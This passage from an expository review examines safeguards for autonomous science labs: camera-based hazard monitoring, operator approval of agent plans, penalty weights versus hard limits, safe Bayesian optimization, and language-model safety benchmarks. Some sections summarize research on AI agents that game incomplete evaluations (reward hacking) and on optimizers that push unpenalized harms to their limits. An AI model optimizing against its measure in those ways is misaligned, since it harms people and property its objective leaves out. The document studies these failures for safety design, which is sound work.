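Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Chemist Eye*, describe a safeguard that monitors people and robots in the room instead of checking commands. Their system, in a University of Liverpool laboratory, combines color, depth and infrared cameras with *vision-language models*, which answer questions about images. It checks for people without lab coats, people who may have collapsed, and hot spots that could be fires. It can then play a warning, message staff, and stop mobile robots or move them out of the way.

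The main results are 88% for spotting hazards and 95% for deciding where the robots should go, both measured by replaying recordings of the laboratory in simulation. For safety reasons, the team started no fires and asked nobody to act out an emergency near a moving robot.

On the first 400 images, the best combination of model and questions recognized the presence or absence of lab coats 97.5% of the time and possible accidents 97% of the time. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues had already reported the 97% figure for accidents in a 2025 preprint. They then added 900 harder images, with up to three people who sometimes blocked one another from view, and accuracy fell to between 83% and 90%, depending on the model and the task. They also give a figure of 88% without explaining how they arrived at it.

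The average also doesn't show which mistakes the models made. On the harder images, one model caught 98% of the people who were down but raised a false alarm for a quarter of those who were not. Another missed 23% of the people without a lab coat.

The 95% depends on how much help the model got. In each trial, the model saw a map with a simulated accident or fire and chose positions for three robots. Sometimes it received no list of positions, sometimes a list of every valid position, and sometimes only the positions outside a safety perimeter. The table combines the results of two models that run without an internet connection. (The paper prints one accident score as 5/5. Its error counts imply 5 out of 10, which is how it appears here.)

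| Positions listed for the model | Successes after an accident | Successes in a fire |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 of 40 | 17 of 40 |
| All valid positions | 17 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Only those outside the safety perimeter | 27 of 40 | 36 of 40 |

GPT-4o mini, an online model given only the third kind of list, succeeded in 38 of 40 trials (95%). The better offline model had the same success rate in the accident trials, succeeding in 19 of 20. A hard limit had removed the dangerous positions before the models chose. Without that limit, the offline models sometimes sent robots close to the fire. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues remark that a person would avoid this after one look at the map.

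They conclude that the models show promise for alerting people but are not yet trustworthy enough to make safety decisions on their own. The infrared camera reports a hot spot in about 0.3 seconds, but a solvent fire can still spread before a robot has time to move. They intend the system to supplement smoke detectors and emergency shutoffs, which remain the primary protection. Newer models may well do better than these older ones, but the gain from the perimeter shows how much a simple rule can contribute.

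### Asking a person first

Alternatively, a person can be part of the outer layer. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) presents a framework for language-model agents that is used in the control room of the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in California. An Osprey agent writes a complete plan before acting. An operator can then approve, edit or reject individual steps, and the software saves its state while it waits. Many other agents choose each action only after seeing the result of the last, which leaves few natural points for a person to step in.

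*Safe-SDL* requires this approval, but Hellert and colleagues let an operator turn it on or off with a short command while the system is running. The facility's policy still requires explicit human approval for actions that write to the accelerator's control system, but not for analyses that only read data. Du and colleagues similarly require approval for actions that change an instrument or can't be undone. They add that an agent's memory of an earlier approval must not replace the record of authorization.

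Approval works best when the plan is short and the danger is visible in it. A chemist who reads that all the catalyst will be added at once has a fair chance of spotting the problem. Approval works less well when requests arrive faster than anyone can study them, and *Safe-SDL* warns that oversight could become a formality. Some processes are also too fast for a person to intervene, so any human decision has to come before they start. Flash Joule heating, which passes a burst of current through a sample, can heat it above 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds.

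People can also step in when results look strange, if the system lets them see what happened. In another of VERID's case studies, an agent diluted dyes repeatedly. Each step should have halved the concentration, but for most of the dyes the measured concentration fell by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5. The agent noticed the discrepancy and attributed it to poor mixing. A human operator then watched side-view video of the wells alongside the log of commands and found two causes. Dense dye was settling at the bottom, where the pipettes drew their liquid, and some tips were partly blocked because they were pressing against the floor of the well. After the agent raised the tips by 1.5 mm and changed the mixing, the factor rose to between 1.92 and 1.99.

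The operator could do this because VERID stores video, commands and measurements on a common timeline. If the system had reported only the final estimate, the operator would not have seen the evidence. The same access would help with safety when a drastic experiment slowly starts to go wrong, but a surprising result appears only after the trial that produced it has taken place.

### Who writes the outer rules

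The main objection to all of these safeguards is that they only move the problem of specifying what is dangerous from the objective to the outer layer. Someone still has to supply the constraints, the function h and the simulation, or draw the perimeter around a fire. If nobody listed a hazard, the layer will allow a command that causes it.

Defenders can reply that the second file is easier to write. Setting a penalty requires weighing harm against information for every design, whereas a temperature ceiling only has to be low enough. The crudest safeguards need very little description. A rupture disk, a thin plate that bursts at a set pressure, protects a vessel without needing information about why the pressure rose, and it works even if every computer has failed.

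The rules can also change more slowly than the algorithm. Du and colleagues keep an agent's tools separate from the software that runs the agent, so a limit built into a tool stays in place when the facility switches to a new language model. Different people can also be responsible for the algorithm and the rules. In *Safe-SDL*, scientists are responsible for the research plan, while safety engineers and compliance officers set the constraints. This is an advantage over the capped dose-finding trials, where the team that stood to gain from a higher cap could also ask for one.

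These replies are strong where the danger is a known quantity, such as pressure, but weaker where the layers share information. *Safe-SDL* claims that no single failure can cause physical harm without getting through several independent layers. But if the simulation and the barrier function rely on the same estimate of a reaction's heat, an error in that estimate defeats both, and a loose temperature probe can give a false reading to every layer that uses it. The paper recommends that independent sensors agree before a critical step, which would help catch a loose probe but not a wrong estimate.

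Errors in the simulator may also matter more when a planner can freely try out commands in it, as VERID's agents can. Among thousands of candidate experiments, those that pass will include some whose danger the simulator underestimates. If extreme settings are expected to yield the most information, an information-seeking algorithm will tend to pick these experiments.

*Safe-SDL* acknowledges that fixed rules also restrict the exploration a laboratory was built for, because they keep it within conditions that people have already characterized. The paper suggests research on operating domains that widen as the system learns, with larger safety margins where it knows less. The outer layer would then depend on a learned model of danger, which can be as overconfident as the one in Schillinger's simulations with only five starting points.

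## The case that a penalty only moves the problem

Penalty weights, budgets, dose caps and temperature ceilings all specify what an experiment should avoid. Skeptics argue that none of them reduces the algorithm's tendency toward drastic experiments, because it still searches for the most informative design they allow. If one of these numbers is wrong or a hazard is left out, a thorough search will tend to exploit the mistake. On this view, the designer still has to decide which experiments are too dangerous, and must express that decision as a formula before seeing what the algorithm will propose.

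### A limit implies a price

A designer who distrusts penalty weights might set a limit instead, but in simple problems the limit implies a weight. Take the straight-line experiment with x² capped at 9. The expected information gain (EIG) is ½ ln(1 + x²), so at the cap one more unit of x² would add about

1 / (2(1 + 9)) = 0.05 nats

Mathematicians call this rate the *Lagrange multiplier* of the limit, and economists call it the shadow price. It equals the penalty weight that led to x = 3. Someone who sets the limit at 9 has in effect decided that a unit of damage is worth 0.05 nats. With a limit of 99, the figure is 0.005 nats.

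The same relationship holds for plans with many trials. Chau, Segers and colleagues (2026), in *cvxoptdes*, present free software that can subtract a weighted cost from the information in a plan, and note that the weight is the Lagrange multiplier of a cost budget. Cheng and Yang (2019) trace the general result to Cook and Wong (1994) and Clyde and Chaloner (1996). They add that almost all numerical methods for problems with limits solve a weighted problem instead, and that finding the matching weights is the major challenge. So even when a committee agrees on a limit, the software will probably have to find the corresponding weight.

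In dose-finding, a committee that debates only the penalty budget may be deciding only the size of the trial. Fedorov and colleagues consider a trial with a fixed budget for the total penalty and no fixed number of patients. If the average penalty per patient is Φ and the budget is C, the trial can enroll C/Φ patients, and its total information is C · M/Φ, where M is the average information per patient. The budget multiplies the information from every plan by the same factor. Doubling it therefore doubles the number of patients but doesn't change the best doses or the share of patients on each, which depend on the penalty formula for a single patient.

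### Limits that no price can reproduce

The equivalence can fail. The usual theorems require concavity, which here means that each extra unit of permitted harm adds less information than the last. The straight-line experiment has this property if harm grows as x². If harm grows as x, the EIG rises faster and faster until x = 1, and more and more slowly after that.

Suppose harm does grow in proportion to x and the designer wants x to be at most 1. No penalty weight produces an experiment within that limit. Above about 0.402 nats per unit of x, the best setting is 0, which means no experiment, and just below that weight it jumps to 1.98, nearly twice the limit. *A note on weighted criteria methods for compromise solutions in multi-objective optimization* (1996) describes the general problem that weighted sums can miss some of the best compromises when the set of attainable results is not convex.

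Statisticians often get around this by spreading trials over several settings and applying the limit to the average. This restores the equivalence but changes what the limit allows. On a dial that runs to 10, an experimenter can keep the average of x at 1 by running one trial in ten at x = 10 and the rest at x = 0. This plan, which a cap of 1 on each trial would forbid, yields ten times as much Fisher information as running every trial at x = 1.

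Rules on a plan's shape can also invalidate the usual proofs. *Tie-breaker* designs treat people with high scores, don't treat those with low scores and randomize treatment for those in between. Designers often require that a higher score never lowers the chance of treatment. *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022) proves an equivalence that still holds under this rule, but only when the objective is linear in the plan.

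The skeptic's claim that limits and penalties are interchangeable is therefore too broad. A cap on every experiment can do things that no penalty can. But someone still has to choose the cap, and a dose-finding trial may treat many of its patients exactly at that limit.

### A penalty that stops growing

Suppose the weight is 0.01 nats per unit of x², but the formula counts damage only up to 100 units, so the penalty can never exceed 1 nat. A designer might cap the damage because a furnace costs the same to replace whether it has cracked or melted, or because a damage sensor has a maximum reading.

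| Setting x | EIG in nats | Penalty in the formula | Net value by the formula | Net value if all damage counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.96 | 0.49 | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| 10 | 2.31 | 1.00 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| 12 | 2.49 | 1.00 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| 20 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 1.00 | 3.61 | −95.39 |

The best careful setting is x = 7, with a net value of 1.47, but every setting above about 11.7 does better. Once the penalty reaches its maximum, further damage no longer lowers the net value, while further information still raises it.

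A search that starts low and raises the setting only while the score improves will stop at 7, because the score falls between 7 and 10. Tests on a dial that ends at 11 would also make the penalty look adequate. A more thorough search, or a dial with a wider range, would reveal better scores at higher settings. Upgrading the algorithm or the equipment can therefore remove the protection even if the penalty stays the same.

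A penalty also has to grow fast enough. In this experiment, each tenfold increase in x eventually adds about 2.3 nats of information, so a penalty that adds only 2 nats per tenfold increase can't keep up. A penalty based on the logarithm of the damage could easily grow too slowly. Some dose-finding methods avoid this problem. In *An information-theoretic Phase I/II design for molecularly targeted agents* (2018), the score that a good dose should minimize goes to infinity at high toxicity, however effective the drug is.

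The last two columns of the table illustrate *Goodhart's law*, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the law depends on the discrepancy between the measure and the true goal, especially on how likely very large discrepancies are. Optimizing the measure too far is useless for the goal in the weak form of the law and harmful in the strong form. Here the discrepancy is zero up to x = 10 and then grows without limit, so pushing the score higher eventually does a great deal of harm.

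*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) recommends limiting how hard a general-purpose AI system optimizes, for example by stopping early. Nobody can work out beforehand where optimization becomes harmful, because that would require a mathematical statement of the true goal. In the table, following this advice would mean keeping the simple search that stops at x = 7. That would work here only because the search starts on the safe side.

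### Harms left out of the formula

A penalty can also omit a harm completely. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this with a person and a robot. The person cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each, but the robot's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point the robot can increase one feature only by reducing another. Each feature has a minimum value, and the robot keeps improving its objective as far as the resources allow.

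Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every feature missing from the objective ends up at its floor. If an omitted feature were still above its floor, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature that counts, so the process would not have settled. Life with the omitted features at their floors may still be tolerable.

The second theorem gives the conditions for a disaster. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be compact.) Second, at least one omitted feature must have a low enough floor. For any level of utility, however bad, there is a floor low enough that the robot will eventually take the person below that level, whatever optimization method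 it uses.

An experiment with two kinds of damage shows how this works. Suppose a laboratory measures one property in each of two samples, using voltage x on the first and z on the second. The total EIG is

½ ln(1 + x²) + ½ ln(1 + z²)

The first voltage does x² units of damage to the laboratory's own oven, and the second does z² units to another research group's detector. Suppose both kinds of damage really matter equally, at 0.05 nats per unit. The table shows what the algorithm chooses when its formula includes both, one or neither. Power is measured in the same units as x² and z². The samples either have separate supplies or share one.

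| Power supply | Damage in the formula | Oven damage, x² | Detector damage, z² | EIG in nats | Value counting both kinds of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for each sample | Neither | 100 | 100 | 4.62 | −5.38 |
| 100 for each sample | Oven only | 9 | 100 | 3.46 | −1.99 |
| 100 to share | Neither | 50 | 50 | 3.93 | −1.07 |
| 100 to share | Oven only | 8 | 92 | 3.37 | −1.63 |
| Either | Both | 9 | 9 | 2.30 | 1.40 |

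With separate supplies, damage to the detector reaches the maximum the equipment can do, as the first theorem predicts. The last unit of that damage yields only 0.005 nats, a tenth of what the other group loses from it. The penalty on oven damage is still worth having, because it protects the oven without increasing damage to the detector.

With a shared supply, the same penalty does more harm than good. The algorithm moves power from the first sample to the second, so the total damage stays at 100 and the experiment yields less information. Raising the penalty on oven damage to 0.5 nats per unit moves all the power to the second sample and lowers the true value to −2.69, though the oven's repair bills alone would make the policy look more successful.

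Leaving a harm out of the penalty doesn't always matter this much. If the second supply stopped at 9 units, the algorithm would make the right choice without any penalty for the detector. Up to about 36 units, the second sample would still be worth more than the damage it caused. A rough limit on power can therefore compensate for a gap in the penalty, even if whoever sets the limit has never thought about the detector. This is one of the better arguments for using a limit and a penalty together.

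Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The robot can keep every feature omitted from the objective at its starting level, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain. In the example, it would leave the second sample alone and set x to 3, for a net value of 0.70. They acknowledge that protecting a large and unknown set of features is hard. Alternatively, the person can revise the objective at regular intervals. They prove that this leads to steady improvement if the robot wastes no resources, the objective always covers the features that matter most at that moment, and the robot changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. A single trial that ruins the detector violates the last condition.

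In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) reach a similar conclusion about an AI agent assumed to respond partly to its evaluation and partly to what its designer wants. For each quality of the agent's work, they divide the weight the agent acts on by the weight the designer intended, and call the result a *distortion index*. If the evaluation has 80% of the influence, every quality it omits has an index of 0.2, so the agent puts too little effort into those qualities. An algorithm that follows only its formula would have an index of 0 for them.

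Wang and Huang's theorem shows that an agent with an incomplete evaluation does worse than the best possible division of effort, but the person may still be better off than without the agent. They also expect the gaps in evaluation to widen as agents get more tools, because tools interact. If each tool and each pair of tools needs its own check, ten tools require 55 checks and twenty require 210. A team that wrote two checks per tool would cover 36% of the required checks with ten tools and 19% with twenty. Pairs matter in a laboratory too, since two chemicals may be harmless until a robot mixes them.

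### What a nat is worth

Even a penalty that lists every harm needs a rule for weighing injuries against information. The definition of a nat, a unit of information, doesn't determine how many nats would justify a burned hand. The number of nats an experiment yields also depends on which unknowns the experimenter counts.

Suppose a trial at setting x is equally informative about five independent properties. If the experimenter counts all five instead of one, the EIG is five times as large, and with a weight of 0.05 the best x² rises from 9 to 49. Counting one property and cutting the weight to 0.01 would give the same x². A scientist could add the other four properties for good reasons and not notice that the experiment had become more than five times as harmful.

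In dose-finding trials, the choice of unknowns can determine whether there is any conflict between treatment and learning for a penalty to balance. According to *Small-Sample Behavior of Novel Phase I Cancer Trial Designs* (2012), if the dose-response curve has only one unknown parameter, the best dose for the patient is also the most informative about the target dose. Fedorov and colleagues find something similar for a straight line with two unknown parameters. A penalized design that counts only information about the best dose becomes the ordinary best intention design. The conflict returns when the design also counts information about the rest of the curve, because some patients then get doses further from the apparent best.

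The exchange rate also depends on units. Chau and colleagues point out that rescaling the costs changes a design that subtracts them. In their example, the software picks 75 runs from 144 possible chemical reactions, with a weight of 1 on cost. Entering the same costs in cents instead of dollars, without changing the weight, would make the penalty a hundred times as large. As an alternative, they divide the information from each reaction by the square of its cost, so the currency doesn't matter. Both methods favor cheaper reactions, but the alternative still has an implicit exchange rate, set by the choice to square the cost.

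The people affected may also want different rates. Fedorov and colleagues distinguish between future patients, the patients in the trial, any one of those patients and the company that pays. In a standard case with 400 patients in the trial, the total squared distance from the best dose is roughly 6 for a well-tuned best intention design and 400 for a D-optimal one. Adding a fixed charge of 0.10 per patient makes the totals about 46 and 440. A charge of 10 makes them about 4,006 and 4,400, so the size of the charge can determine whether protecting the patients in the trial looks important.

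Trial designers have ways to choose such numbers. A rate is easiest to discuss when the two quantities it compares are in the same unit. *Approximate Dynamic Programming and Its Applications* (2010) describes escalation with overdose control, a method that penalizes a dose above the maximum tolerated dose more than one equally far below it. If an overdose of 1 mg is three times as bad as an underdose of 1 mg, the best choice is the dose with a 25% chance of being too high. Doctors can debate whether that chance is acceptable. They can also say which combinations of benefit and toxicity they consider equally good for a patient.

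These rates compare one outcome for a patient with another, so they don't set a value on information. Rosenberger and Gao (2014) show that designs that look for a single best dose can have trouble converging if the prior is wrong, and they introduce a coefficient that trades ethical gain against information. They use simulations and two hypothetical redesigns of trials to help choose the coefficient. A team can then compare how many patients would be harmed and how often the trial would recommend the wrong dose. These figures are much easier to judge than a number of nats, although the simulated harm is only as realistic as the dose-response curve the team assumes.

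### Ceilings on the value of information

The temptation to seek more information is often weaker than in the straight-line experiment. There, θ can be any real number, so there is always another decimal place to learn, and the EIG has no upper limit. But many scientific questions have only a few possible answers. For these, entropy can't fall below zero, so the EIG can't exceed the entropy of the prior. With 16 equally likely hypotheses, the limit is ln 16, or 2.77 nats, however extreme the experiment is.

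Any penalty above 2.77 nats is then enough to deter an experiment, if the experimenter is free to run nothing. Above that level the exact rate doesn't matter, so 3 nats and 3,000 have the same effect. Even a penalty that stops growing can work. The earlier maximum of 1 nat was too low, but with these hypotheses a maximum of 3 nats would rule out every experiment that reached it. The most an experiment can be worth also falls as evidence comes in, and is 0.69 nats once two equally likely hypotheses remain.

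This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can set a sensible penalty without knowing the true exchange rate, but it has limits. If a run has a 1% chance of wrecking the furnace, its expected penalty is only 1% of the penalty for a wreck, so the penalty for a wreck must exceed 277 nats to be sure of deterring the run. A longer list of unknowns also raises the ceiling. A thousand independent yes-or-no questions with even odds have a total entropy of 693 nats. And a penalty that no amount of information could outweigh is in effect a hard limit, so someone has to decide which experiments it applies to, though that is still easier than finding the right penalty for each one.

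If information is valued by the decision it serves, its value has a ceiling even when θ is continuous. No experiment can be worth more than learning the answer for certain. Economists call this limit the *value of perfect information*. For the company deciding whether to adopt a new process, it was 0.399 in units of profit. An experiment whose expected damage costs more than that isn't worth running, and this comparison doesn't require converting nats into money.

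But the ceiling rises with the stakes. Suppose θ is the average benefit of a new drug, with the same prior, and a million people will take it if the trial shows that it helps. The value of perfect information is then 399,000 units of benefit. Compared with that, serious harm to a hundred volunteers could seem justified. The Declaration of Helsinki exists partly to forbid this kind of calculation, so for important decisions the ceiling can't replace a limit that protects each participant.

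### Checking the numbers

Skeptics can grant all of this and still say that a person has to choose the weight. Defenders reply that other people can at least examine and dispute a written weight. Fedorov and colleagues discuss adding random variation to the doses as another remedy for best intention designs, but they prefer penalties because these let an experimenter quantify ethical and cost constraints.

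Because each limit is equivalent to a penalty weight, an auditor can also compare the limits that different laboratories set. If one laboratory limits x² to 9 and another limits it to 99, the first limit is equivalent to a penalty of 0.05 nats per unit of damage and the second to 0.005. If the experiments and the damage are alike, someone should be able to explain the tenfold difference. A team that sets a penalty weight can likewise publish the limit it implies.

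Simple checks would catch several of the mistakes described above. Plotting the penalty against the damage shows any point where the penalty stops growing. Recalculating the best design with the original list of unknowns shows whether a longer list has made the experiment harsher. Wang and Huang's index can help to check the weights, because an auditor can compute it before an AI system is deployed, using the formula and experts' views of what should matter. In the laboratory with two samples, oven damage would have an index of 1 and detector damage an index of 0, which would expose the problem immediately. But the auditor could calculate the index for detector damage only if someone had already thought of that kind of damage.

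## Whether a hazard can be modelled before it is met

Even when a hazard is known, someone has to estimate the dose, pressure or speed at which it begins. Penalties, caps and learned safe sets all rely on a model for this estimate. Defenders of these methods hold that engineers usually know enough to start safely and can learn the rest from readings. Skeptics reply that the readings all come from the safe side of the threshold, so any prediction about the dangerous side rests on an assumption.

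### How rough the hazard may be

The safety proof for SafeOpt, which tries only settings that its model classifies as safe, requires the right kernel, a known limit on the noise and a number B that caps the roughness of the unknown function f. Roughness here means the *RKHS (reproducing kernel Hilbert space) norm*, which measures how far and how abruptly a function swings compared with the shapes that are normal under the kernel.

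With the usual Gaussian kernel, a bump of height 1 that is as wide as the kernel's length scale has a norm of 1. If the bump is only 75% as wide, the norm rises to 1.26, and at 71% it is 2.36. At 70% the norm is infinite, so no value of B is large enough. An experimenter who picks a length scale one and a half times too long can therefore lose the guarantee.

The algorithm also uses B. A valid safety bound lies b standard deviations below the prediction, where b is B plus a term for the noise. If the true norm is 10, b must be more than 10.

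In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) reviewed the known formulas for the norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into an upper bound. Some formulas need the exact values of the function, which the experimenter is trying to learn, and others give only lower bounds. An engineer may know that pressure rises by at most 2 bar per unit of heating, but these formulas can't convert that limit into an upper bound on the norm.

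### What practitioners do instead

As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every working version of SafeOpt has replaced the valid b with a rule of thumb, usually a constant of 2, 3 or 4. They acknowledge that this has often worked. But SafeOpt is meant for settings where even one violation is unacceptable, so nobody can try several constants on the real equipment and keep the one that caused no accidents.

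They first tested the bounds alone, on 100 random functions with a norm of 10. With b = 2, the true function strayed outside the bounds in 27% of the data sets on average, and the rate varied enormously from one function to another. (The readings covered only a quarter of the range over which they checked the bounds, which makes the test a harsh one. Still, a safety method has to make predictions where there are no readings.)

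They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with 20 trials per run. Performance in the table is how far the chosen design got from the safety threshold toward the best possible value. The algorithm was supposed to keep the chance of a violation below 1% for every function, except in the first row, where the fixed b gives no such guarantee.

| Setting | Runs that never got started | Runs with a violation | Same, for the worst function | Performance |
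|---|---|---|---|---|
| b fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 89% |
| B = 2.5, a quarter of the true norm | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 89% |
| B = 10, the true norm | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| B = 20, twice the true norm | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 77% |

With B = 2.5, the average violation rate was 0.9%, which appears consistent with the algorithm's guarantee, but the rate for the worst function was more than 13 times the guaranteed limit. A laboratory has one furnace rather than a hundred to average over, and it cannot know beforehand whether that furnace resembles the worst function.

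Caution can also prevent an experiment from starting. Even with B set to the true norm, nearly a third of the runs never started, and doubling B to be safe raised that share to two-thirds. An engineer whose algorithm does not start will be tempted to lower B until it does, and the early readings will not show when B has become too low.

The kernel matters as much as the norm. Fiedler and colleagues report that when the assumed length scale was four times too long, violations occurred in 12.57% of all runs but in only 9.43% of runs (943 of 10,000) for the worst function. These figures can't both be right, because the worst function can't have a lower violation rate than the average. Either figure is about ten times the guaranteed limit of 1%.

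### Replacing roughness with steepness

Fiedler and colleagues propose an alternative called Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, or LoSBO. It drops the norm and relies on two numbers that an engineer can interpret: the largest possible measurement error, E, and the steepest slope, L (the Lipschitz constant). After a reading y at setting x, a setting x′ counts as safe if

y − E − L·|x − x′| ≥ h

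where h is the safety threshold. This is SafeOpt's own test, except that y − E replaces the lower bound from the Gaussian process. The result holds with certainty, not just with high probability, as long as L and E are correct.

LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to choose which safe setting to try, but no longer to determine which settings are safe. A poor kernel can therefore waste trials without causing an accident, and the user is free to adjust b. Fiedler and colleagues don't prove that LoSBO will explore well, and they suspect it would not in some odd cases. On the same 100 functions, though, it reached 91% performance with no violations, and only 0.018% of its runs failed to start.

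LoSBO was certain to avoid violations in this test because Fiedler and colleagues set L by measuring the slope of each true function on a fine grid and adding 10%. L is the one fact about the hazard that a laboratory would have to guess. The test does show that someone who knows L loses little by ignoring the norm.

### Is a slope easier to know?

*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) argues for L because engineers can derive it from physics or detailed simulations, and control engineers have long worked with such bounds. A slope also has units, so engineers can debate whether 2 bar per unit is plausible, which they cannot do for a norm of 10.

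Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, consider a Lipschitz constant about as hard to estimate as a norm, and point out that functions tend to be roughest where they are unsafe. Suppose a machine multiplies any deviation from its resting position by a factor a at every step. After 100,000 steps, a deviation of 1 shrinks to about 0.00005 if a = 0.9999, but grows to about 22,000 if a = 1.0001. Someone who tested only lower, stable values of a would see the final deviation barely change with a.

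The experimenter therefore can't simply estimate L from early data. Fiedler and colleagues make the same point, noting that the measurements needed to estimate a slope already have to be safe.

For some hazards, the measured quantity barely changes until the danger is reached. The pressure in a vessel of methane and air hardly depends on the methane concentration until the mixture can burn, and then a spark makes the pressure jump. An engineer can instead limit the concentration, which changes gradually, but must already know the concentration at which methane burns. The engineer needs that knowledge to choose what to measure, before choosing a value for L.

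Tokmak and colleagues try to learn the norm from data instead. Their method generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the readings so far and calculates their norms. It then uses a value near the top of that list or a neural network's estimate, whichever is higher. In a test on 200 functions with known norms, the estimate was too low only twice. They also tuned the controller of a real pendulum in 30 trials, all of them safe.

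With the settings Tokmak and colleagues used, the proof guarantees at least an 89% chance that a whole series of experiments is safe. It assumes that the true function comes from the same source as the random functions the algorithm generates. They acknowledge that this amounts to having a "sampling oracle" and imposes a prior on the function. Their method replaces a guess about one number, B, with a guess about what kinds of functions are likely. The second guess improves as readings accumulate, which is an advantage over a B fixed at the start.

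### Twenty-eight trials in a test car

In *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025) used a version of LoSBO to tune the steering controller of a self-driving Opel Astra. The car drove laps of a closed track at up to about 55 km/h, and the algorithm adjusted the controller between laps. A setting was unsafe if the car strayed more than 2 meters from its planned path, or if it turned faster than 0.2 radians per second after the software simulated a 1-meter deviation from that path.

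The first run tuned one setting of the controller over 15 trials and improved its performance by 70%. The second run tuned three settings together over 13 trials and improved performance by 28% from its own starting point. Neither run broke a limit.

The Lipschitz constants came from expert knowledge and simulation. For the distance from the path, the constant was 4 meters across the full range of a setting in the first run and 10 meters in the second. If a lap's largest error is 0.5 meters and the noise is at most 0.1 meters, a constant of 4 certifies settings up to 35% of the range away, while a constant of 10 certifies only those within 14%.

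The experiment shows that engineers can write down a usable L for a familiar machine they have already simulated, and that the algorithm still finds improvements. It is much weaker evidence that the constants were right. Faults in the communication protocol gave the algorithm some false readings, and Menn and colleagues count the lack of violations as a sign of robustness. But the guarantee holds only if no reading is off by more than E. A high enough false reading could have led the algorithm to certify a dangerous setting, and luck or a generous margin may have prevented this. In 100 simulated runs of each set-up, the older SafeOpt method did not break a limit either, so this task was not hard enough to tell the two approaches apart.

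### Learning from experiments that fail

Chemists often learn only whether a synthesis worked, not how close a failed one came to succeeding. *Anubis* (Hickman, Tom and colleagues, 2025) compares ways to search when nobody knows beforehand which experiments are possible. Its algorithms use two models. One predicts how good a result would be, and the other, trained on past successes and failures, predicts the probability that an experiment will produce any result.

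An algorithm can combine the two predictions by multiplying them, by excluding every candidate whose probability of success is below a threshold, or by giving that probability more weight as failures accumulate. The simplest alternative omits the second model and records each failure with the same value as the worst result so far.

One test used a published computer screening of 1,276 possible solar-cell materials. Of these, 111 were stable, and only 7 of the stable ones had the desired properties. The figures below are based on the average percentages Hickman and colleagues report for finding one of the seven.

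| Strategy | Trials needed | Failures among them |
|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | about 174 | about 156 |
| Ignore failures | about 114 | about 99 |
| Record failures as the worst result | about 54 | about 43 |
| Exclude candidates with less than a 50% chance of success | about 52 | about 39 |

Strategies that learn from failed experiments have about 60 fewer failures than strategies that ignore them. (The paper reports about 180 fewer, which doesn't fit its own percentages.) Even so, one of the best strategies failed three times for every success.

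More caution doesn't always reduce the number of failures. In a second test, the algorithms looked for the most potent of 270 possible drug molecules, most of which a chemist could make. Excluding candidates with less than an 80% chance of success cut the failure rate to 20%, from 33% when the algorithm ignored failures. But the cautious search took about 44 trials instead of 21, so it had about nine failures instead of seven. For 174 of the molecules, the test relied on a prediction of whether the synthesis would work.

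Hickman and colleagues assume that failures are "inconvenient rather than catastrophic". This is sensible for their purposes, because a failed synthesis wastes an afternoon and some reagents. The assumption doesn't hold for a reactor that can explode, since a laboratory can't cause 39 explosions to learn which conditions to avoid.

*Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints* examines many real-world benchmark problems and finds that in all of them the best design lies on the boundary between designs that work and designs that don't. Staying well away from that boundary would avoid most failures, but it can also mean missing the best results. The search therefore needs an accurate model near the boundary, where a small error produces a failure.

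Unlike the synthesis, the test car gives warning of a hazard. It drifts 1 meter off its path before it drifts 2, so readings from safe laps provide some information about unsafe ones. A yes-or-no outcome gives no such warning, so an algorithm with no other data can find the safety boundary only by crossing it.

### Why a missing result is not a warning

A record of failed experiments doesn't reliably show which experiments are dangerous. Syntheses fail for many harmless reasons, such as a low yield, a fragile product or a sample too dim for the instrument. A reaction that gives off a toxic gas can also have an excellent yield and be recorded as a success.

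Xu and colleagues distinguish between infeasible, invalid and valid preparations, and note that a missing result can depend on both how the experiment ran and what happened in it. Suppose 12 of 100 runs produce no reading, ten because a pipette clogged and two because the vessel overheated and burned out the sensor. A model trained to predict missing readings will mostly learn where pipettes clog. Discarding the 12 runs is worse, because the remaining 88 include no overheated vessel, and a temperature model trained on them will underestimate how hot the vessel can get.

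Someone therefore has to find out why each run failed. Xu and colleagues treat this diagnosis as an action that uses up resources, carries its own risks and can alter the sample. For example, opening a vessel to see what went wrong may be more dangerous than the run was.

### Asking a language model

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about laboratory accidents, so they might supply the knowledge that the readings can't. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024) built *LabSafety Bench* to test how well such models handle safety problems in scientific laboratories. They worry that researchers trust the models too much because the models seem to understand. No model they tested scored above 70% on identifying hazards.

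These results cover models of the generation of GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so the 70% does not measure what AI can do in late 2026. A better score would help, but it would have to be very high because a procedure can contain several hazards. If a model catches each hazard 90% of the time and its misses are independent, it would catch every hazard in a procedure with five of them only 59% of the time.

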